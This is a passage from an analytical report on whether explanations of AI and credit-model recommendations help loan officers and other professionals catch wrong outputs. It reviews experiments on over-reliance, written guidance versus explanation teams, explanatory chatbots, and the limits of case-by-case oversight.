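People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once did far worse than people with no help on the questions the AI got wrong. The forcing designs recovered less than half of that loss. Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing as when people saw the suggestion at once, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right. The averages imply that people answered about 67% of those questions correctly with forcing, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion at once.

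Whether that trade is worth making depends on how often the model is wrong. With a model that is right nine times in ten, the same rates would give an overall accuracy of about 66% without forcing and 63% with it. This is only an illustration, because people might behave differently with a better model. But a design that helped with an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time may not help a bank whose model is more accurate. Forcing may still be worthwhile if the rare mistakes are very costly.

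The experiment does not show that deciding first is better than simply waiting, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Everyone who saw the AI's suggestion also saw an explanation, so the low score when the AI was wrong may come from the suggestion, the explanation or both.

Participants also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them from the AI's mistakes. The more they trusted and liked a system, the worse they did when it was wrong. On the harder test of choosing both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, their score rose from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance.

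Having loan officers decide before they see the model's output takes time, so a bank might require it only for large loans or for a random sample of files. It would also give the bank a record of each officer's own judgment. The bank could then see how often officers change their decisions after seeing the output, and test whether a formula that combines an officer's estimate with the model's does better than letting her revise her decision.

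### Advice from a language model

Some recent experiments use advice from language models, which can argue as fluently for a wrong answer as for a right one. The results of *From Text to Trust* and *Engaging with AI* gave little reason to expect that written explanations would help people reject wrong outputs.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked for changes that accuracy scores would not show. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words, including misleading words that seemed to fit, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some participants received no help, and some received only a recommendation. Others received a recommendation with either an explanation and signs of uncertainty or tools for exploring other interpretations. Another group received the tools without a recommendation. GPT-4 had produced the advice in advance, and the researchers set its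 accuracy at 70%.

Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. The signal was the theme, so a lower criterion means that people needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Compared with no help, a recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The criterion did not change significantly for people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those with only a recommendation. People who knew more about the task had greater sensitivity, but their criterion still shifted.

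The researchers call this a hidden bias. In their example, a forensic analyst comes to accept weaker evidence against a suspect while her overall accuracy stays the same. Something similar could happen at a bank if explanations made its fraud analysts more willing to block customers' cards. The analysts would miss fewer frauds but wrongly block more cards, and a report that counted only total errors would not show the change.

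At the baseline, participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, with a criterion of about 1.16, so the recommendations moved them towards neutral. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether missing a theme is worse than reporting one that isn't there. The experiment also measured how well people spotted themes, not directly how well they spotted GPT-4's mistakes. For a bank, the finding is mainly a reason to count misses and false alarms separately before and after adding an explanation.

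### The cost of checking

People sometimes follow a wrong answer even when the explanation could have shown them the mistake. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. They suggest that in earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read it.

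A simplified version of the argument is that checking is worthwhile when

p × b > k

where p is the chance that the output is wrong, b is the benefit of catching an error and k is the cost of a check. Suppose one loan recommendation in ten is wrong and a full check takes 15 minutes. An officer who checks every file spends 150 minutes for each error she finds, even if she never misses one. With 40 files a day, checking would take her ten hours. If an explanation cuts the check to one minute, she spends ten minutes per error and 40 minutes a day.

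Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes in five studies involving 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a path from the start would reach. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, improved accuracy. Mazes that size are hard to solve alone, but tracing a highlighted line is fairly easy. When the AI gave the same path in words ("left, up, right"), the explanation did not reduce over-reliance compared with the suggestion alone. The written path took far more effort to check than the highlighted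 one.

The researchers then made the mistakes obvious by changing the colour of the path where it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. The true rate may not be zero, since the group was so small, but the result shows that people will reject a wrong answer when they can see that it is wrong.

People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent. They valued explanations more when these saved them more work. In a choice worth up to 100 credits, they gave up about 19 more credits for highlighted paths than for written ones.

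A bank that counts closed files but gives no credit for caught errors gives officers less reason to check recommendations, and a better explanation may not make up for that. Rewarding every override would be no better, because officers could earn the reward by rejecting recommendations that were right. The bank would have to reward just the overrides that proved correct, and it can identify those only in some cases.

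### Making an error easy to see

The maze task provides the strongest evidence that explanations can help people reject wrong outputs, but it is an unusually favourable case. Its explanations were always accurate and showed the mistake itself, which anyone could confirm on the screen. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that explanations such as Shapley values give only a rough idea of how a model reached its output and do not necessarily show whether that output is correct. They also caution that the task was low-stakes and that some participants enjoyed it.

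An experiment with a real model's mistakes gives some further support. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they had not learned to read. A neural network had classified each digit, and participants rated from 1 to 5 how correct the classification was. The explanation was three other images from the class the network had chosen.

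The software showed one group the images closest to the digit in question. These can make a mistake look plausible, because they resemble the digit even when they are odd examples of their class. It showed the other group typical examples of the class, so a misclassified digit stood out. The second group rated wrong classifications 2.49 on average, compared with 2.83 in the first group. Ratings for correct classifications were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35.

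That pattern suggests that participants were better at detecting wrong outputs and didn't just trust the model less overall. The gain was modest, and half of the classifications were wrong, far more than a loan officer would see. Because every group received an explanation, the experiment shows that one choice of examples was better than another, but not that either was better than no explanation.

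The same idea might improve the examples of similar past borrowers that some banks show their officers. The five past borrowers most similar to an applicant on parental leave will also have low incomes, so a high risk score may look reasonable. If the screen instead showed typical borrowers from the group the model has learned to treat as risky, the officer might see people whose pay had stayed low for years and notice that the applicant was different. A bank would need to test this before relying on it.

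How much an explanation can help in lending depends on the kind of error. Suppose the model used an income of £3,100 because someone left a zero off £31,000. A loan officer can spot the mistake in seconds if the screen shows the income next to the payslip. Most people in the FCA's experiment caught an error of this kind. Faulty reasoning takes longer to find, because the officer has to know what the model should have considered. No check on the day of the application can reveal a mistake that depends on later events, such as the loss of a job.

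The fraud analysts seem to have wanted something similar. After their experiment, they asked for more context, such as whether the highlighted facts were accurate and how they compared with earlier decisions. A list of the facts that moved the score most showed them where to look, but they still had to check those facts themselves.

Even a faithful list of the model's reasons may not be enough for staff to catch an error. If the model receives identical facts about an applicant on parental leave and one on permanently low pay, both files will show the same score and reasons. Staff can tell the two apart by reading the employer's letter, which gives the return date, so showing them that letter beside the income figure may help them catch the error more than a better explanation of the model would.

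## Written guidance and explanation teams compared

No published study appears to have given some model users written guidance and others an explanation team, then compared how well the two groups rejected wrong outputs. A bank choosing between the two has only indirect evidence from one experiment on reading and conversation, trials of leaflets and visits aimed at doctors, and tests of chatbots that explain models.

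### Asking an expert or reading alone

Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, came closest to making this comparison. They showed 120 people, many of them university students and staff, three image-recognition models that gave identical answers on five pictures. The models' accuracy on a standard set of images was 84%, 72% and 57%. Participants had to pick the model that would do best on new pictures, and could tell the three apart only by explanations highlighting the parts of each picture the model had relied on.

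Half of the participants then spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations. The others typed questions to what they thought was a chatbot, but a human expert wrote the replies. When everyone repeated the test, the people who had asked questions were significantly better at choosing the model, and they reported more understanding and trust. Reading produced no such gains, and it made people less willing to accept the explanations.

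People evidently learned something from conversation that they did not get from reading. But the readers did not have a short note that answered common questions, which is what a bank would give its officers. The task, choosing between models, was also closer to a validator's job than a loan officer's, and nobody in the experiment had to reject a wrong output.

### Where each has the advantage

| | Written guidance | Explanation team |
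|---|---|---|
| Reach | Every officer who opens it | Officers who ring, while the team has time |
| Cost per decision | Falls as decisions increase | Depends on how many questions officers ask |
| Consistency | Same words for everyone | Answers may vary between team members |
| Timing | Immediate, but possibly out of date | Slower, but based on the current model |
| Questions | Only those the writer foresaw | New ones, if the team can run the model and look up old loans |
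| Independence from developers | Depends on who writes and checks it | Depends on who manages the team |
| Records | The exact text and its date | Only what the team writes down |
| Feedback to developers | None, unless someone collects comments | Patterns across many calls |

A team that visits staff may still not reach all of them. In *Is untargeted educational outreach visiting delivered by pharmaceutical advisers effective* (Eccles, Steen and colleagues, 2007), most of the English general practices that were offered two visits about antidepressants accepted only one.

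Independence matters more for a team than for written guidance because people can be very persuasive. Soumerai and Avorn (1990), in *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making*, based their method of visiting doctors on the techniques of drug company sales representatives. They cite research in which primary care doctors' beliefs about several drugs were closer to the companies' messages than to the scientific evidence. A team that reports to the model's developers could become very good at selling the model. Validators can check a half-page note line by line, but they can't listen to every call, so a bank would do better to put the team under its risk department.

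### What a team would have to save

Suppose a bank has 200 loan officers who each handle 20 files a day for 220 days a year, or 880,000 files a year. The bank could update a written note once a year or employ a three-person explanation team. If each officer called the team once a month, the team would have about two hours to investigate each question. These figures are invented.

| Yearly cost | Written note | Team |
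|---|---|---|
| Producing it | £17,500 (50 days' work at £350) | £210,000 (three people at £70,000) |
| Officers' time at £25 an hour | £2,500 (30 minutes' reading each) | £10,000 (2,400 calls of 10 minutes) |
| Total | £20,000 | £220,000 |
| Per file | 2p | 25p |

*When Is It Cost effective to Change the Behavior of Health Professionals* gives a rule for choosing between options with equally good outcomes: the savings from changed behaviour must exceed the cost of changing it. Here the team must save the bank £200,000 more than the note does. On the earlier figures of £5,400 per default and £600 per lost good customer, the team would need to prevent 38 more defaults (one in every 63 calls) or 334 more wrongful rejections (one in every seven).

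Those numbers overstate the team's value, because nobody can know in advance which borrowers will repay. On the earlier figures, the bank earns an average of only £180 from approving an applicant on parental leave whose risk the model has overestimated. The team would have to bring about roughly 1,100 such approvals a year, or nearly one for every two calls.

Catching wrong approvals is worth more. If the model recommends approving applicants whose true risk is 30%, each loan loses the bank £1,200 on average, so stopping 167 of them would pay for the team. But officers have less reason to question approvals, so the team might have to look for doubtful ones itself.

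The team could also recover its £200,000 cost by finding a single fault in the model. The fault would have to affect 1,100 parental-leave applicants a year, including those who apply on the website, and the developers would have to correct it. A bank could get some of this benefit for about £16,000 a year by paying someone £350 a day to spend a day a week reading the reasons officers record for their overrides. A full team is easiest to justify where the questions need investigation.

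### Leaflets and visits for doctors

Medical researchers have tested both approaches on professionals at work, usually to change which drugs they prescribe. In randomised trials, printed materials increased the share of decisions that followed recommended practice by a median of 4 percentage points compared with no intervention, and the middle half of the results ranged from 1 to 9 points. Printed materials probably made little or no difference to patients' health.

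In an educational outreach visit, a trained person visits professionals at their workplace. *Educational outreach visits* (2007), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, covered 69 trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. The median improvement was 5.6 points, with the middle half of results between 3 and 9. The median was 4.8 points for prescribing and 6.0 for other kinds of practice. Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025) reviewed later studies in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* and found a median change of 4.0 points in the 36 they considered most reliable.

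The difference between 5.6 and 4 points is not a reliable measure of how much better visits are, because the trials covered different behaviours and doctors who already follow a guideline have less room to improve. SUPPORT Summaries' *Do educational outreach visits improve health professional practice and patient outcomes?* (2016) notes that the comparison groups in the Cochrane review included some doctors who had received printed materials. Some of the 5.6 points may therefore be a gain over print. However, 26 of Rome and colleagues' 36 studies combined visits with something else, such as feedback on each doctor's prescribing, so the visits may not account for all of the improvement.

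Pinto, Heleno and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination*, compared the two approaches more directly. They randomly assigned 38 Portuguese practices, with 239 family doctors, to receive visits or only to have access to the same three guidelines on a government website. The visitors, mostly doctors, discussed each guideline for 15 to 20 minutes. They asked about the family doctor's usual practice, answered objections and left a summary.

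The visits made no detectable difference after one, six or 18 months. For example, one guideline recommended omeprazole, the cheaper stomach drug, and at 18 months it made up 46.3% of prescriptions of its type among the visited doctors and 47.2% among the others. The visitors completed 89% of the planned visits, so poor delivery does not explain the result. Howie, Klar and colleagues (2021), in *Printed educational materials directed at Ontario family physicians do not improve adherence*, found that printed materials also failed to get doctors to follow diabetes guidelines more closely.

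Soumerai and Avorn had better results when they aimed visits at doctors who often prescribed the drugs in question. Doctors who received two short visits reduced inappropriate prescribing by 14% compared with doctors who received none, and the second visit added substantially to the effect. Soumerai and Avorn also stress finding out why a doctor prescribes a drug. More facts about aspirin won't change the mind of a doctor who prescribes stronger painkillers because patients demand them. Similarly, if an officer knows about the parental-leave fault but avoids overrides because of the paperwork, she needs a shorter form, and a note or a team won't help her much.

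The medical trials are useful to a bank because they measured what busy professionals did, not what they said they had learned. They suggest that a bank should expect modest gains from either approach and should not assume that a personal visit will work better than a document. The effect sizes do not carry over to lending. A visitor usually wants doctors to prescribe one drug more or another less, so more compliance counts as success. More compliance with a warning is not enough for loan officers, because they need to override only the wrong recommendations. The visitors also taught general lessons, whereas an explanation team can investigate the file an officer is working on.

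### Chatbots that explain a model

A chatbot could in principle answer each officer's questions for little more than a document costs. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach with 306 people, who each judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, saw the recommendation of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their decision.

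One group saw only the recommendation. Another also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including Shapley values and counterfactuals. The other three groups could get the same explanations from a chatbot. One chatbot used fixed menus, another added prompts about the facts the person had considered most important, and the third used GPT-4 to answer questions people asked in their own words.

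| Help with the AI's recommendation | Correct overall | Switched when the AI was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Minutes in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Menu chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Menu chatbot with prompts | 64% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

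The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, and no group matched the AI's 70%. But all four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, and this effect was significantly larger with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the dashboard.

He and colleagues added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their original registered plan. Each person also saw only about three wrong recommendations, so the individual rates rest on very few cases. They report that this group understood the model's reasons worst, but they measured understanding by comparing the facts people called most important to their own decisions with the facts that most influenced the model's recommendations. This measure is doubtful because someone could understand the model perfectly and still decide for other reasons.

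The chatbot also took up people's time. The GPT-4 group spent 40 minutes longer in the study than the group without explanations, or about four minutes more per application. Four extra minutes on each of 880,000 files would cost the bank nearly £1.5 million a year, far more than the team of three would. Officers would probably use a chatbot less than the participants, who had to look at two explanations for each case, but a bank should still include officers' time in the chatbot's cost.

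In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with written guidance. They asked 42 working adults to predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from a readable model. The researchers had trained the model on too little data, so it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. Everyone saw charts of how each fact affected the prediction. Half could also read questions and answers about the charts, while the others could ask a language model with access to the prediction model.

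Participants practised on 16 cases, eight of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true figure each time. They then made new predictions without either kind of help.

| Result | Written answers | Chatbot | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in rentals | 97.9 | 100.7 | 120.6 for the model alone |
| Questions about how the model works | 47% correct | 50% correct | 20% by guessing |
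| Questions about where it goes wrong | 31% correct | 34% correct | 17% by guessing |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change this, but with about 21 people in each group, the study would probably have missed any difference smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations. Both groups did better than the model, but there was no unaided group for comparison, and the result may be due more to practice and common sense about the weather than to either kind of help. Participants also made little use of the help, and loan officers with a queue of files may not ask many questions either.

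Other recent tests mostly measure understanding or opinion. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) reports that an automated system improved non-experts' understanding, acceptance and trust. *SimXAI* (2026) describes an addition to an existing chatbot. In 30 sessions, it helped people correctly answer substantially more questions about explanations, and 80% of them preferred it. Xuan and colleagues built a chatbot to correct misreadings. It has more promise for oversight because participants answered the test questions without it, so they had learned something they could use alone. But none of these results shows whether people would reject more wrong outputs.

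Professional knowledge may make a difference. DHInsights describes a test in which a language model's explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did, but the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. That would be useful in a bank if officers referred cases to someone else when they were unsure. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which 30 healthcare professionals found a model's assessments clearer after conversation, but also notes a concern that fluent answers could increase over-reliance.

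For now, a chatbot looks like a poor substitute for a team. A good team can tell an officer that the model is wrong about her applicant, because it can check old loans. The chatbots in the loan experiment could only explain the model's reasons, and people took those reasons as grounds to agree with the model. A bank could give a chatbot access to old loans, but the bank would need to test whether officers caught more errors.

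### Documents for routine cases, people for unusual ones

Combining a note with a team seems the obvious compromise. At 2,400 calls a year, the team would discuss fewer than three files in every thousand, so officers would need something else for the rest. They can use a note for common questions, and the team can add a line whenever several officers ask the same new question. Soumerai and Avorn recommend short printed materials as part of a visit, so the note and the team can support each other.

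An officer has to recognise that a case is unusual before she calls the explanation team, and an applicant on parental leave can look like anyone else on a low income. The officers who most need help may also be the ones who feel sure they understand the model. Once a bank has a team, it may neglect the written note, assuming that anyone with a problem will call. Officers may then get different answers from the note and the team.

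A bank could reduce the first problem by using software to select which files go to the team. The software might refer an application when the employer's letter mentions leave, or when the income on file differs greatly from the payslip. The rules would have to be narrow, because referring even 1% of files would produce 8,800 cases a year, nearly four times as many as the team of three could investigate. Rules cover only the faults someone has thought of, so the team should also check a small random sample.

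A bank should probably start with the note, because it is cheap and there is little evidence for a team. It could then add one or two people if officers' questions and reasons for overrides reveal problems that the note can't solve. A lender whose products or customers change often might need them sooner, because its note would go out of date faster.

### A trial that would settle the matter

A trial could randomly assign bank branches to four arms. All officers would see the score and the usual reasons. One arm would get nothing more, one would get the note, one the team, and one both. Assigning whole branches would stop officers with the note from passing it to colleagues without it, a risk that Pinto and colleagues avoided by assigning whole medical practices.

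Over ten weeks, each officer would receive 100 test files, two a day, mixed in with her normal work. Researchers would make these files from old applications with the names removed. Officers would know that some files were tests, but neither they nor the team would know which ones. Decisions on the test files would not affect any customer.

Ten of the 100 recommendations would be wrong, to match a model that is right nine times in ten. Researchers would create these errors deliberately, so that they knew the right answer without having to wait for a loan to end:

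- Three would rest on a wrong income that the officer could check against a payslip.
- Four would involve parental leave, which the note covers.
- Three would involve a fault that the note does not mention, such as treating a seasonal worker's quiet months as permanent low pay.

A trial would favour the written note if it included only parental-leave errors, and the explanation team if it included only new faults. Half the errors in the trial should be wrong approvals.

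The main outcome would be the share of wrong recommendations that officers override. Researchers would also count how often officers override correct ones. They would also record minutes per file, the cost of each prevented error, and whether anyone told the developers about the new fault. A second set of files six months later would show whether the effects lasted.

Suppose officers with the note catch 40% of errors and the bank wants to detect a rise to 50% with the team. For a comparison of two arms, the number of officers needed in each is

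n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

δ is the difference to detect, 10 points, and σ is the standard deviation of officers' catch rates. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive. With ten errors per officer, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points. If officers' true catch rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 15 points, σ is about 22 and n is 76.

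Officers in the same branch tend to behave alike, so each adds less information than an independent person would. With m officers in a branch and a correlation of ρ between them, researchers must multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Pinto and colleagues found a correlation of 0.305 between doctors in the same practice for one of their two main outcomes. With five officers per branch, a correlation of that size multiplies the required sample by 2.22, to 169 officers in each arm. Allowing for 15% of officers to drop out, as Pinto and colleagues did, raises this to about 200 in each arm, or 800 officers in 160 branches overall.

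The correlation is the weakest assumption. Pinto and colleagues' estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.47, and they found no significant correlation for their other main outcome. A pilot in a few branches would give a better figure. A bank with 200 officers could compare just the note with the team, but after dropouts it could reliably detect only a gap of about 14 points, so several banks would have to take part. This would also help because a trial with a single explanation team could not separate the value of having a team from the talents of its three members.

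## Whether explanations make human oversight effective

The fourth premise in the case for explaining, that good decisions on individual cases add up to effective oversight of the model, may be false. Every loan officer at a bank could read and understand the explanations, and override the model mainly when it is wrong, yet still miss a pattern across many cases. Noticing such a pattern is a different task from correcting one case, and an explanation of a single output helps mostly with correcting that case.

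### Faults that no single file reveals

Suppose a model approves 70% of men and 64% of equally creditworthy women. An officer opens the file of a woman it has declined and reads that her short time in the job and her existing debts raised her risk score. Both reasons may be accurate, but nothing on the screen shows that similar men are approved more often. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size, with a 5% risk of a false positive, someone would need about 960 applications from each sex. An officer who handles 20 files a day would need about five months to see that many, and would have to keep a careful tally. The 200 officers in the earlier example together handle that many in half a day, so an analyst with the bank's records could find the gap quickly.

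Drift is a similar problem. It occurs when the world changes and the patterns a model learned from old cases stop holding. If the bank makes 1,000 loans with an average predicted risk of 5% and 70 borrowers default instead of the expected 50, chance is an unlikely explanation. An officer who approved 100 of those loans would see about seven defaults instead of five, and seven or more would occur by chance nearly one time in four. The explanations on her screen could all be faithful without revealing the drift, because they describe how the model reached its scores, not whether default rates have changed.

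A global explanation can tell officers about a pattern, such as the fault with parental leave, but only after someone has found it.

### Declined applicants leave no repayment record

A bank learns when a borrower defaults, but it has no repayment history for an applicant it rejected, so it can't tell from its own records whether she would have repaid. If 60 of the model's 100 wrong recommendations are wrongful rejections and the officers follow them all, the bank will never identify any of the 60 from those records.

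Officers therefore learn more from approved loans that default than from applicants they wrongly reject. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) quotes a business adviser at a German bank who described customers who looked sound to him but whom a colleague opposed because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. The colleague could not weigh that default against the firms in the sector that the bank had turned away and that would have repaid, because nobody knows which they were.

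Developers have the same problem when they retrain the model. If the bank declines nearly everyone on parental leave, the new training data will contain few such borrowers with a known outcome, so the fault can persist through repeated updates. Overrides supply some outcomes, but officers tend to approve the applicants with the best evidence. If those applicants repay well, that does not show how the declined applicants would have done.

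A bank can find out how often the applicants it normally declines would default by approving a random sample of them. It would need about 160 loans to tell a true default rate of 7% from the model's 14% with the same certainty as before. On the earlier figures, the bank would expect to lose £38,400 on these loans if the true rate is 14% and gain £28,800 if it is 7%. Lending to people who can't repay also harms them, so the bank would have to limit the test to applicants with scores near the cut-off. An explanation can't replace this test, because it can show that reduced pay raised an applicant's score but not whether the higher score was accurate.

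### A biased model and 1,411 professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest test of whether professionals counteract a biased model. The experiment involved 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

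The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. For the lending task, each applicant received a loan of 100 units, worth €4.30, which a project turned into 300. Applicants could then return any amount, and they returned 108 on average. For the hiring task, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes.

The researchers trained two models on these results for each task. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Each professional then made 12 choices, each between two applicants, and earned more if the applicant they picked repaid more or solved more sums. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair model's advice and 477 had the generic model's.

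Without a model, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans did not shrink. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the biased advice.

They also did not follow either model closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, and the groups with a model earned no more than the group without one. Still, a weak influence on each choice was enough to turn a preference for women into a preference for men, and no one could have detected that change from their own 12 choices. A manager might even have concluded that oversight was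 vigorous, because people departed from the model so often.

Gaudeul and colleagues gave everyone who had a model the same types of explanation. Participants saw how much importance the model gave to each characteristic (a global explanation) and a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics (a local explanation based on LIME). The researchers also warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations helped or hurt compared with advice alone, but it does show that explanations and an explicit warning together were not enough to stop the bias.

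The setting may have made failure more likely. Participants earned money for picking applicants who performed well, not for being fair, and nobody was responsible for preventing discrimination. The professionals also had no information about the applicants that the generic model lacked, so they had little basis for correcting its mistakes. A compliance officer with a duty to look for bias and access to thousands of decisions would be in a much better position.

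Thirteen participants later joined interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This data would show each of them patterns they cannot see in single cases.

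### What lending staff can do about a decision

The German lending study described earlier, by the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, shows how much oversight depends on the organisation around the officer. Züger and colleagues held a roundtable with 13 experts and then interviewed 19 experts, ten of them employed by lenders. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retiring. The payment would easily cover the ten months until his pension started, but the rating system would treat him as having no income.

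The adviser easily understood why the system would reject this customer. He could disagree with it because he also knew about the severance payment and the pension, and because the bank let its staff handle unusual cases outside the system.

Züger and colleagues also identify influences that have little to do with understanding the model. Staff may be more cautious if their bonus depends on accurate forecasts rather than the total amount lent. They may hesitate to depart from a recommendation if a single wrong decision could have serious consequences for them. The researchers recommend appointing someone to oversee the whole decision process and keep the people in it informed, which would also give staff somewhere to report patterns they notice. The study can't show which of these influences matters most, because it has no data on how the loans turned out. It also can't show how staff would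 do with a machine-learning model, because the systems followed fixed rules.

Bank staff can also lose the power to decide altogether. In *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (2021), Strich, Mayer and Fiedler studied loan consultants after a model had taken over their lending decisions. A good explanation could help such a consultant answer a customer's questions or spot a mistyped income, but she would still be unable to reject a wrong decision. Anything she noticed would contribute to oversight only if it reached someone who could change the model.

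### Screeners who caught faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) reports that staff at a child-welfare hotline did catch a model's errors in real work. The screeners took calls about possible abuse or neglect and decided whether a social worker should visit the family. A model gave them a risk score for each call, but some of its inputs were miscalculated, so the score shown was sometimes too high or too low. The researchers could later work out the correct score and check what the screeners had done.

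The screeners were more likely to send a social worker when the score they saw was too low than when it was correct. Those decisions were often sound. When the score shown was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, the social workers they sent opened a case more than half the time.

Results for the service as a whole also improved after it introduced the model. Before, social workers opened a case for 18% of the families they visited and linked another 19% to a case that was already open. Afterwards the figures were 21% and 23%, so the share of visits that led to neither fell from 63% to 56%. This comparison can't separate the model's effect from other changes in the same period. It also has the same gap as the lending data, because nobody visited the families whose calls the screeners had set aside.

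The screeners had information that did not depend on the score. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, the miscalculated inputs concerned families' earlier involvement with child welfare, and the screeners could look up the correct history in their data systems. They had also heard the call. A loan officer is in a similar position if she can compare the income on her screen with a payslip, but not if she sees only the score and its reasons.

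The screeners corrected individual calls, which is the easier part of oversight. They could have done this without any of them recognising the common cause of the wrong scores, and that fault would have continued to affect any case they missed.

### Lenders with a slider

The best evidence that lenders can improve on a model comes from trade credit, in which a supplier lets business customers pay later. For *Machine + Man* (2019), Costello, Down and Mehta worked with a company that used a neural network to give suppliers a risk score and a recommended credit limit for each customer. They randomly gave half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower the limit, and told them to use their expertise and private information. The other half saw only the recommendation. The suppliers had almost 500,000 customers between them.

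Suppliers with the slider departed from the recommendations 18% more than suppliers without it, and their customers' payments and credit scores later improved more. The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for customers that were easier to find out about, apparently because the model's data already covered most of what the suppliers knew about them.

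The suppliers did worse on credit risk when competing for a customer, although their sales to those customers grew. They may have accepted the risk deliberately to win business. Bank officers with sales targets could similarly use overrides to approve doubtful loans, which could help or hurt the bank depending on how much the extra business earned.

One of the researchers sat on the advisory board of the company that ran the platform, and the experiment was short. Trade credit also differs from a personal loan, since a supplier may deal with the same customer every month. But the random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute the improvement to the slider, which let lenders use what they knew without giving them any new explanation of the score.

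Encouraging staff to evaluate AI recommendations critically may also help. In a field experiment, Tian Lu of Arizona State University found that loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to do this, as he told ASU News in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

*Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had default rates 6.8% lower than loans underwritten by people. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complex ones. The gap was also wider where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. The experiment compared people with an algorithm, not people who were checking one, so it does not contradict the slider result. It does suggest that a loan's difficulty is not by itself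 a good reason to send it to a person.

### Information, authority, time and incentives

The studies differ in too many ways to rank fairly, but the conditions people worked under partly explain the results.

| Study | Facts the model lacked | Power to depart from the model | Incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | None beyond those in the generic model | Full | Pay for picking applicants who performed well | Bias passed into decisions |
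| *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* | The call and the family's correct history | Could override | Not tested | Caught many scores that were too low |
| Costello and colleagues | Private knowledge of customers | Slider | The supplier's own money, and sales | Better on little-known firms, riskier under competition |

Information the model lacks seems to matter most. Without it, a reviewer has to find the model's mistake using the same facts the model used, and the model is usually better at combining them. *The Value of Man in "AI + Man"*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, studies a lender where an AI model processes every small-business application and loan officers make the final decision. The officers' written comments include a firm's prospects, family support, referrals and the background to a lawsuit or a dip in cash flow, according to *Discussion*, a set of slides on the study. A list of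 the model's reasons would contain none of these, though it might remind an officer to ask about them.

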